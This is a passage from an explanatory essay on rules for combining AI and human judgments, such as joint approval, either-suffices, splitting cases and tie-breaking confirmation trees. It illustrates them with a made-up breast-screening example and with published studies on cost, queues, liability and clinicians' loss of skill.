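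Both offices can truthfully say that the AI and a person must agree, but the first requires agreement to punish and the second requires agreement to release. The second office catches 290 more fraudsters and punishes 1,620 more innocent people, or about 5.6 for each additional fraudster. Anyone who thinks punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go should prefer the first office.

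An office could also require agreement for both outcomes, so that a disagreement leaves things as they are. The default then depends on whether the suspect's payments stopped during the investigation, since a disagreement neither restores nor ends them. To avoid a fixed default, the office would need another way to settle disagreements, such as a third judge.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, looked at programmes that used an AI as an independent reader. The change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending on how often the AI and the radiologists disagreed and how the programme settled those cases.

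An AI and a person whose errors rarely overlap need a good default even more, because they disagree more often. Xu and colleagues found that on Hidden Agenda, one of their datasets, people and the AI almost never erred on the same item and disagreed on about 60% of the items. When such a pair agrees, it is almost always right, but a fixed default would settle most of the cases without using any information about who is right.

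### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The theory behind these rules comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an organisation's structure affects its errors when everyone in it is fallible. They compared two ways of choosing projects. In a *hierarchy*, which is a joint-approval design, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, and only projects that both accept go ahead. In a *polyarchy*, which follows an either-suffices rule, two firms choose independently, so one can accept a project that the other has rejected.

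If each evaluator independently accepts a certain project with probability *p*, its chances are

hierarchy: *p*²

polyarchy: *p* + (1 − *p*) × *p* = *p*(2 − *p*).

A polyarchy therefore accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones than a hierarchy does. The difference between the two formulas, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that a project gets one vote for and one against. The 1985 discussion-paper version calls this a "mixed review" and concludes that the organisation should accept such projects, as a polyarchy does, if they make money on average, and reject them, as a hierarchy does, if they lose money.

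The same test works for the screening programme. Its mixed reviews include 290 women with cancer and 1,620 without, so recalling all of them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Since the AI and the radiologist are not equally good, the decision can also depend on which of them flagged the woman. Only the AI flagged 980 of the women, and 170 of them have cancer. Only the radiologist flagged the other 930, and 120 of them have cancer. The two groups have 4.8 and 6.8 healthy women for each woman with cancer, and these are the ratios at which the best rule changed earlier.

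Sah and Stiglitz also show why the default matters. If a project goes ahead unless both evaluators veto it, one supporter is enough, so the organisation makes the same choices as a polyarchy. If one veto stops a project, the organisation makes the same choices as a hierarchy.

The analysis so far assumes that evaluators' error rates are the same whatever the structure. Sah and Stiglitz then let evaluators choose how demanding to be, and found that those in a polyarchy set a higher standard. They do so because nobody checks what they accept, and because the other evaluator has already rejected some of the projects they see. Evaluators in a hierarchy can be more lenient because each project has to pass two checks.

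When evaluators' standards are fixed, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. This can reverse when evaluators adjust their standards. In one such example, where good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good.

A radiologist might adapt in the same way. If her recalls take effect only when the AI agrees, she may recall women on weaker evidence than she would alone, so her old error rates would be a poor guide to how the new design would perform. The AI won't adapt unless somebody changes its threshold, but that is easy to do. Berger and colleagues note that designers can choose a machine's balance between the two errors, while it is hard to train people to strike a particular balance. A programme that adopts joint approval could lower the AI's threshold so that it blocks fewer justified recalls, but it would lose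 some of the protection against false alarms.

### When a pair beats both of its members

The mixed-review test identifies the better default, but that default may still do worse than the person or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues use *synergy* to mean that a pair is right more often than either the person or the AI alone, and they worked out when this happens.

Their basic set-up assumes that the AI and the person err independently, and that each is right more than half the time on positive cases and on negative cases. They consider four simple rules: always follow the person, always follow the AI, joint approval and either-suffices. All four satisfy *Agreement*, the condition that a verdict shared by both judges is final. The assumptions alone guarantee only that a rule with Agreement is right in more than a quarter of cases, because two independent judges who are each right more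 than half the time are both right more than a quarter of the time.

The main theorem doesn't depend on independence. It states that a rule with Agreement achieves synergy if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

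The pair's decision differs from the AI's only where it follows the person's judgment instead. Each of those cases either corrects an AI error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the pair is more accurate than the AI if the corrections outnumber the new errors. The same argument applies when comparing the pair with the person. If the AI is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the AI also beats the person, so the pair beats both as long as the person's corrections outnumber the new errors.

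Joint approval always resolves a disagreement as a "no". It achieves synergy if most of the cases that only the AI flagged are negative, and so are most of those that only the person flagged. The made-up programme easily meets both conditions, since 810 of the 980 cases that only the AI flagged are negative, as are 810 of the 930 that only the person flagged. But joint approval does more harm than either judge alone when a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. Synergy is defined by accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally, so a programme in which misses do more harm should weight the false alarms removed and the misses added by the harm each does, as in the test that Sah and Stiglitz proposed.

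Final decisions sometimes violate Agreement, for instance when a doctor changes her mind about a case on which she and the AI agreed. A more general theorem covers such cases and states that the pair achieves synergy if the net gains from siding with the person and from siding with the AI each exceed the net loss from overturning shared verdicts.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven medical datasets. Clinicians first judged each case alone, then saw an AI's output and made a final decision. Because the AI only advised, the data show whether clinicians chose well between their own verdict and the AI's, not how a fixed rule requiring both to agree would have performed. The AI was simulated in five of the seven datasets. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the published counts, with positive and negative cases pooled.

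| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | Sided with person against AI: right / wrong | Correlation of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 0.04 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 0.35 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 0.01 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 0.16 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 0.37 |
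| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 0.13 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 0.36 |

Synergy appeared in the spinal X-ray, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesion datasets. Human correction failed in the other four. The largest gain, on the spinal X-rays, came from only 12 images. The doctors reading those X-rays also broke Agreement, correcting 10 errors they had shared with the AI but changing 16 shared correct answers into errors. They still achieved synergy because they chose well when their verdict and the AI's conflicted.

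Campagner and colleagues recommend reducing the overlap between human and AI errors, but their data suggest that this isn't enough. On knee scans, the errors were almost uncorrelated, but there was still no synergy because the radiologists too often preferred their own verdict when the AI was right. On colorectal lesions, there was synergy even though the correlation was among the highest. With less overlap, one judge could correct more of the other's errors, but the final decision still has to side with whichever judge is right.

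All four failures occurred where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In each, clinicians wrongly kept their own verdict at least five times as often as they wrongly adopted the AI's. On the knee scans, they kept a wrong verdict 238 times when the AI was correct, and gave up a correct verdict for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues call failure with a more accurate AI a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Judging by these counts, the larger problem was that clinicians too rarely accepted the AI's corrections.

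## Settling disagreements with a further judge

The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' datasets had to choose between their own earlier verdict and the AI's, and they often kept their own when the AI was right. In a tie-break design, someone who has not yet judged the case makes that choice.

Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed the version that Berger and colleagues later analysed in detail as the *hybrid confirmation tree*. If the first two judges disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the outcome is always the majority verdict of three judges. The third judge is needed only when the first two disagree, since her vote couldn't otherwise change the result.

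### Accuracy and readings

Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- the first person and the AI are both right: *h* × *m*
- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h*
- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*.

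These add up to

tree's accuracy = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*.

The first person reads every case and the second reads only the disputed ones, so

tree's readings per case = 1 + *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*m*.

The natural comparison is a majority vote of three people, in which the third person also judges only when the first two disagree. Replacing *m* with *h* in the accuracy formula gives the accuracy of this vote, which needs 2 + 2*h*(1 − *h*) readings per case. If every judge is right 80% of the time, both methods are right 89.6% of the time, but the tree needs 1.32 readings per case, compared with 2.32 for the majority vote.

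When the AI and the people are not equally accurate,

tree's accuracy − majority vote's accuracy = 2*h*(1 − *h*) × (*m* − *h*).

The first factor, 2*h*(1 − *h*), is the probability that two people disagree, and the remaining vote matters only when they do. The tree is therefore more accurate than the three people whenever the AI is more accurate than a single person.

The order of the judges affects the number of human readings but not the verdict. If two people judged every case and the AI settled their disputes, the verdicts would be the same, but each case would need two human readings.

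### The tie-break on ten thousand cases

In the made-up screening programme, the AI and the first radiologist disagree on 290 women with cancer and 1,620 without. A second radiologist with the same error rates reads these 1,910 images. She misses 58 (20%) of the disputed cancers. The first radiologist and the AI both missed another 30, so the total is 88 missed cancers. She also wrongly recalls 162 healthy women, in addition to the 90 whom the other two both flagged, which makes 252 false alarms.

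| | Misses | False alarms | Readings | Harm, if a miss counts nine times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 150 | 900 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Split | 120 | 520 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| Tie-break | 88 | 252 | 11,910 | 1,044 |
| Majority of three radiologists | 104 | 252 | 21,940 | 1,188 |

The tie-break does the least harm of the designs so far, but it needs almost four times as many readings as the split. It also depends on the second radiologist doing as well on disputed images as on others, which is unlikely because disputed images tend to be hard.

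In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 cancers are hard to see, and radiologists miss 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. The AI and the first radiologist then disagree on 220 cancers, 100 of them hard. The second radiologist misses 72 of the 220, about a third, although she misses only a fifth of cancers overall. Adding the 65 that the AI and the first radiologist both miss gives 137 misses instead of 88, only slightly fewer than the 150 the AI misses on its own.

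### Six datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing data from six sets of cases. For each case, they took the answers of people who had judged it without seeing the AI's answer. They formed every ordered pair of these people, added the AI's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. For the majority vote, they did the same with groups of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | AI | Tree's gain over majority vote |
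| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma, images taken with a skin microscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Neural network | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma, ordinary images | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Neural network | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 lay people | Neural network | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 lay people | Simple statistical model | 2.3 points |
| World events, forecasting competition | 52 | 111 lay people | Statistical model of trends | 10.4 points |
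| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 members of the public | Language model | 4.5 points |

The tree was more accurate than the majority vote on every task, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. These results use the AI threshold that made the tree most accurate on each dataset, but the gains were similar when the team chose the threshold using some cases and tested it on others.

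However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six tasks. By switching to the tree, an organisation that already relied on the AI would have paid for human judgments and made more errors. The choice of threshold can't explain this, because the team had chosen the threshold that suited the tree.

Because this was a reanalysis, nobody worked as a tie-breaker. A person who knows she sees only disputed cases might take more care or judge them differently in some other way.

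### Why the AI did better alone

The tree departs from the AI's verdict only when both people contradict it. It therefore beats the AI if two people correct the AI's errors more often than they overturn its correct verdicts. With independent errors, this means

*h*² × (1 − *m*) > (1 − *h*)² × *m*.

This condition is easy to meet. Two people who are each right 60% of the time can improve on any AI that is right less than 69% of the time. The limit rises to 84% if they are each right 70% of the time, and to 94% at 80%.

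On the melanoma images, the AI's lead may have been too large for people to improve on its answers. *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) compared dermatologists with a neural network on the 100 microscope images, 20 of which showed melanomas. On average, the dermatologists caught 74.1% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 60% of the harmless spots. When the network caught the same share of melanomas, it cleared 86.5% of the harmless spots. Overall, the dermatologists were right about 63% of the time and the network about 84%. Two people who are right 63% of the time can't improve on an AI that good, even if their errors are independent. Berger and colleagues trained a different network, so the gap in their study won't be exactly the same.

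The rearrest data need another explanation, because there the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report that the lay people in the original experiment were right 62% of the time. Their own statistical model was right 68% of the time on the same defendants. If the errors of two such people and such a model were independent, a tree would be right about 70% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone.

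But their errors were probably far from independent. Participants read short descriptions that gave a defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. The model Berger and colleagues used relied on just two facts, age and the number of earlier offences. If a young defendant with a long record does not reoffend, both people and the model are likely to have predicted wrongly.

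To measure this overlap, Berger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of cases by chance. If they agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5.

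The team then modelled the effect of overlap by treating the first person as a leader. The AI and the second person each copy her answer with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. The judges in the tree don't actually copy each other, but this is a convenient way to generate judges who make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. If their errors are independent, the tree is right 91.2% of the time, well above the AI. If kappa is 0.5 both between the two people and between the first person and the AI, the tree's accuracy falls to 83.4%. That is below the AI but above the 82.4% accuracy of a majority vote among three people with the same kappa. The six datasets show the same ranking.

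In five of them, people agreed with one another more than with the AI, even after allowing for chance. (On rearrest, the two levels of agreement were nearly equal.) This helps explain both findings. The AI is a better second judge than another person because it repeats fewer of the first person's mistakes. But the tie-breaker is another person, so when the first person wrongly contradicts the AI, the tie-breaker is too likely to make the same mistake.

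Some earlier results were more favourable. Andersen and colleagues reported that the tree beat both the experts and the algorithm at diagnosing skin lesions. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found that the tree could beat the algorithm when the people were highly skilled, because they disagreed with the algorithm on the right cases.

An organisation could therefore reserve its best people for breaking ties, which takes less of their time than reading every case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues sorted people in five datasets into three groups by skill. Their estimates imply that replacing a tie-breaker from the weakest group with one from the strongest raises the tree's accuracy by about 18 percentage points if the first person is weak, and by more than 8 if that person is strong. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the team ranked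 people using the same kind of unaided judgments that it then fed into the tree, so some may have ranked highly through luck.

The tree's weakness becomes more serious as AI improves. The language model in the last dataset dates from 2024. In 2026, ForecastBench reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would make mistakes, because two people could still outvote the AI. If people were right 80% of the time and erred independently, the tree would be wrong in 4% of cases, and in more if people's errors overlapped.

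### From a hierarchy to a polyarchy

The AI's threshold determines which kind of error the tree is more likely to make. At a threshold of 0, the AI flags every case. A woman is recalled immediately if the first radiologist also flags her, and otherwise goes to the second. A recall therefore needs only one radiologist's vote, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. At a threshold of 1, the AI flags nobody. A woman goes home if the first radiologist clears her, and otherwise goes to the second, so a recall needs both radiologists' votes, as in a hierarchy.

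In the made-up programme, the results are:

| AI's threshold | Misses | False alarms | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (flags everyone) | 40 | 1,710 | 18,300 |
| Current setting | 88 | 252 | 11,910 |
| 1 (flags nobody) | 360 | 90 | 11,700 |

At both extremes, the AI contributes no information about the individual woman. Its fixed vote only determines which cases need a second reading and the outcome when the radiologists disagree. Between the extremes, a programme can set the threshold according to how harmful it considers each type of error, which it cannot do with a majority vote of three people.

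Berger and colleagues found that on every task, at least one threshold gave the tree both higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than the majority vote. But the AI alone offers the same flexibility. When the team plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, the tree's results followed the shape of the AI's curve but were worse.

### What human approval secures

Berger and colleagues recommend the tree over small groups of people as long as the AI is at least as good as the average person. They also prefer it to the more accurate AI, arguing that the tree guarantees "human agency and accountability" because at least one person approves every final decision.

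The tree does prevent the AI from bringing about an outcome that no person supports. Somebody who examined the case must have reached the same verdict, and the organisation can ask her for her reasons. The people can't copy the AI's answer as long as they don't see it. Hiding it from the tie-breaker takes some care, because she can work it out if she knows that there is a dispute and learns the first person's verdict.

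But one person may approve a decision that another would reject. Two radiologists in the made-up programme would disagree on 1,940 of the 10,000 images, and the AI's vote decides the outcome for all of them. In 970, the second radiologist sides with the AI against the first. In the other 970, the first radiologist agrees with the AI, so the programme never asks the second, who would have objected. The first radiologist can't overrule the AI by herself, since her disagreement only sends the image to the second.

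Approval is also a weak safeguard against the AI's errors. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues examined disputes between the first person and the AI in ten datasets. Tie-breakers supported the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but rejected its verdict in only 47% of those where it was wrong. In the other 53%, a second person approved an error that the first had avoided. A tie-breaker also never sees the errors that the first person and the AI share, which make up 120 of the 340 errors in the made-up programme.

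The guarantee also does not limit how an organisation sets the threshold. If the programme set the threshold to 0, it would recall 1,710 healthy women instead of 252, and a radiologist would still have approved every recall.

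## What each design costs

To find out whether the tie-break design is worth its extra readings, we can add their price to the earlier cost formula:

total cost = (misses × price of a miss) + (false alarms × price of a false alarm) + (readings × price of a reading).

### Who goes first

As with the tie-break, the order of the judges under joint approval changes the number of readings but not the verdicts. If the radiologist goes first, she reads all 10,000 images. If the AI goes first, she can skip every image it clears, because her vote alone cannot produce a recall. The AI flags 850 women with cancer and 900 without, so she reads 1,750 images. Under the either-suffices rule, if the AI goes first, its flag settles the recall, so she reads only the 8,250 images it does not flag.

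If the AI reads first, joint approval becomes a kind of split design. The AI alone clears some women and the radiologist decides the rest, so the AI's verdict is the routing rule. The programme saves readings but can no longer measure how often the radiologist would have flagged a cancer that the AI cleared. The radiologist also knows that the AI has flagged every image she reads, which may sway her.

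### Break-even prices

Suppose a reading costs 1 unit, a false alarm costs 20, and a miss costs *M*. With the AI going first where that saves readings, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Misses | False alarms | Readings | Total cost | Cheapest when a miss costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 200 | 900 | 10,000 | 200*M* + 28,000 | never |
| AI alone | 150 | 900 | 0 | 150*M* + 18,000 | never |
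| Joint approval | 320 | 90 | 1,750 | 320*M* + 3,550 | less than 49 |
| Split | 120 | 520 | 3,000 | 120*M* + 13,400 | 49 to 111 |
| Tie-break | 88 | 252 | 11,910 | 88*M* + 16,950 | 111 to 440 |
| Either suffices | 30 | 1,710 | 8,250 | 30*M* + 42,450 | more than 440 |

Each limit is the cost per miss at which two neighbouring designs have the same total cost. Compared with joint approval, the split prevents 200 misses but costs 9,850 units more in false alarms and readings, so its total cost is lower when a miss costs more than 9,850 / 200, or about 49 units. The tie-break prevents another 32 misses and adds 3,550 units, or about 111 per miss prevented. The either-suffices rule prevents 58 more and adds 25,500 units, or about 440 per miss prevented. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in earlier sections, it costs 180 units and the tie-break has the lowest total cost.

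These limits are sensitive to the assumptions. If a reading costs 2 units instead of 1, the tie-break is never the cheapest design, and the split is cheapest when a miss costs from about 56 to 381. Joint approval with the radiologist going first is cheapest only when a miss costs less than 8.

The share of positive cases matters even more. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 women have cancer, while the error rates and the shares of positive and negative cases that the AI is unsure of stay the same. Joint approval is then cheapest until a miss costs 564 units, because there are far fewer cancers to miss and slightly more healthy women who could get false alarms. The split is cheapest from 564 to 942 units, the tie-break from 942 to about 5,000, and the either-suffices rule above that.

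The table leaves out the cost of the AI. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put it at £5.91 per examination in British breast screening, of which £2.02 is the licence and the rest covers computing, governance and staff time. A reading by a radiologist or radiographer costs £25.11. Every design except the person alone runs the AI on all the images, so including its cost would add the same amount to each of these designs and leave their ranking unchanged.

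### Mammography at real prices

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula of this kind to American screening, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, and compares three strategies. In "expert-alone", a radiologist decides every case, and in "automation", the AI does. In "delegation", the AI clears women whose risk score falls below a threshold and a radiologist decides the rest, so a recall needs the approval of both, with the AI going first.

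They priced a reading at $167, the follow-up of a suspicious finding at $1,224 to $2,612, and a missed cancer at $756,156 to $1,157,866. The figures for a missed cancer are average payouts in malpractice cases. Using them in effect assumes that every missed cancer leads to a successful claim, which overstates the hospital's legal bill, although in theory the price allows for the chance that a patient never sues. The formula doesn't include the harm to the woman herself.

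The data came from a public contest in which 18 algorithms scored 25,657 mammograms. About 1.1% of the women had cancer, so the team repeatedly drew samples in which 0.127% did, the rate it assumed for the general population. With low AI and lawsuit costs, delegating to the best algorithm reduced the cost per mammogram from $497.92 to $343.69, or 31%. With high AI and lawsuit costs, it reduced the cost per mammogram from $553.10 to $456.53, or 17.5%, and only the best four algorithms were worth using. These savings are probably somewhat overstated because the team chose the thresholds on the same images it used to measure costs.

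Their mathematical model also shows when each strategy wins. A useful starting point is to compare recalling nobody with recalling everybody. Recalling nobody is cheaper if

share of women with cancer < (price of a follow-up) / (price of a miss).

At the study's prices, the right-hand side is between 0.11% and 0.35%, so breast cancer usually counts as rare in this sense. When it does, paying a radiologist makes sense only if her improvement over recalling nobody is worth more than her fee. In the contest data, she caught 85.6% of cancers and wrongly flagged 9.5% of healthy women. At the lowest prices for follow-ups and lawsuits, that improvement is worth about $704 per mammogram, far more than her $167 fee.

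When a radiologist's work is worth much more than her fee, a weak AI should have no role, a middling one should clear the low-risk cases and leave the rest to her, and a strong one should decide every case. The better the radiologists are, the better the AI has to be before full automation is the best choice. When radiologists add little financially, automation is almost always cheapest. If cancer is rare and the radiologist is poor at telling sick women from healthy ones, splitting the cases may never be the best choice, and an improving AI goes directly from having no role to deciding every case. A law that made hospitals pay more for an AI's miss than for a radiologist's would shift the choice back towards radiologists.

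Hill and Roadevin found that automation was already the cheapest option in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They simulated the lives of women invited to screening from the age of 50, using the accuracy a commercial AI achieved in a Swedish trial. They measured health gains in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year in full health.

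| Strategy | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Change in quality-adjusted life-years per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two readers (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One reader and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |
| Two readers and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |

All the health gains are tiny, so staff costs determine the ranking. At the £20,000 per life-year that British authorities use, the AI alone ranks first and one reader with the AI second. But moving from one reader with the AI to the AI alone saves about £128 per woman and adds 29 deaths per 100,000 women, or roughly £440,000 saved per additional death. The estimated health effect of the AI alone is also uncertain, with a range that includes a net loss.

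Models from other countries show the same trade-off between savings and health. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, leaving low-scoring cases to the AI and giving higher-scoring ones to a single reader saved the most on screening, but it cut the health gain from 10.8 to 5.2 quality-adjusted life-years. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026) found that false alarms affected the results most. AI-assisted reading was the best value when a life-year was valued at less than about 30,000 Singapore dollars, and the AI alone was more attractive above 35,000 to 40,000.

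### Queues

The formula uses a fixed price per reading, as if a programme could always buy one more. Hill and Roadevin cite Royal College of Radiologists figures showing a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in Britain, projected to reach 39% in 2029. When staff are scarce, sending one more case to a person delays all the cases behind it.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) therefore gives each referred case two costs, a fixed fee for the review and a waiting cost that rises ever more steeply as the queue grows. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition for keeping the queue under control:

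load = (cases arriving per hour × share sent to people) / (number of reviewers × cases each can review per hour) < 1.

Waits become long well before the load, the share of reading capacity in use, reaches 1. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrival and reading times, the average wait is load / (1 − load) reading times. Suppose the made-up programme has capacity for 3,300 readings in the time 10,000 images arrive. Joint approval with the AI first uses 53% of this capacity, and the average wait is about one reading time. The split uses 91%, and the average wait is about ten reading times. If the AI is unsure of 200 more images, that wait rises to 32 reading times. Under the tie-break and the either-suffices rule, this staff could not keep up, and the queue would grow without end.

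A fixed routing threshold is a poor fit for such a programme because, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out, when capacity is limited, the burden of a referral depends on the current state of the queue. A doubtful image may be worth referring on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), spending longer on reviewing one AI draft also increases the wait for other tasks.

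False alarms also take up staff time, because someone has to examine the women who are recalled. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would increase the work on recalls from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. This increase is larger than the time the programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with an AI. An either-suffices rule could therefore leave radiologists busier than before, even though they read fewer screening images.

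### Rare cancers

So far we have assumed that the radiologist misses 20% of cancers whichever images she reads. In practice, people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancers made up only about 1% of what the 14 participating radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%.

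Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the setting changed along with the share of cancers. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed they were judging real patients. *The message matters* (2024) lists many laboratory experiments in which people also miss rare targets more often than common ones.

The order of readings affects this problem because it changes the mix of images in the radiologist's pile. Under joint approval with the AI first, 49% of her images show cancer. Under the either-suffices rule, fewer than 2% do. If she missed 30% of the cancers in that second pile, the either-suffices rule would miss 45 cancers instead of 30, and it would overtake the tie-break only when a miss cost more than about 590 units, compared with 440 before. Joint approval might benefit from the richer pile, though people also tend to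 raise more false alarms when targets are common. (In the hospital study, the false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance.)

### Liability

A radiologist who blocks a recall that the AI supports takes a legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, who considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it.

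The order in which a person and an AI review a case affects how much the person is blamed for a mistake. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care when he looked at the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after the flag.

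This is a problem for joint approval because the order that jurors punished more, in which the AI flags images first, is the one that requires less reading. To record her own opinion before seeing the AI's flag, the radiologist would have to read all 10,000 images instead of 1,750. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. If a radiologist approved every flag to protect herself, joint approval would produce the same results as the AI alone, with 900 false alarms instead of 90.

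The effect may extend beyond American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. The German physicians rated acceptance 6.0 and rejection 5.3 on a seven-point scale. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings differed little between doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it. Participants were reacting to short written cases, while real trials involve competing experts and much more evidence.

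### Loss of skill

A design may also change how skilled its people are. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

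Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. With the AI switched on, the share was 25.3%, no better than before its introduction. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offered a rival explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025). The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the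 bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou added that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, accepted the drop but suggested that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the task. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study raised hypotheses that still need proper trials.

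Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and afterwards showed no clear change from their starting rate. A Japanese study discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) also found no decline over three years, though it covered a single centre and the AI's developers were among its authors.

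The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Even so, it could persist in a programme that never switches its AI off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

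All these doctors saw the AI's marks as they worked, as in an advice design. In a split design, the radiologist needn't see the AI's output, but she gets less practice and sees hardly any easy images. Nobody knows whether that erodes her skill. If her sensitivity fell by a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, the split would miss 188 cancers instead of 120, and using the AI alone would be cheaper whenever a miss cost more than about 120 units. Having her read 1,000 of the cases the AI was confident about, for practice, would cost 1,000 units. If that preserved her skill, it would lower the total cost whenever a miss cost more than 15 units.

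## When the person sees the AI's answer first

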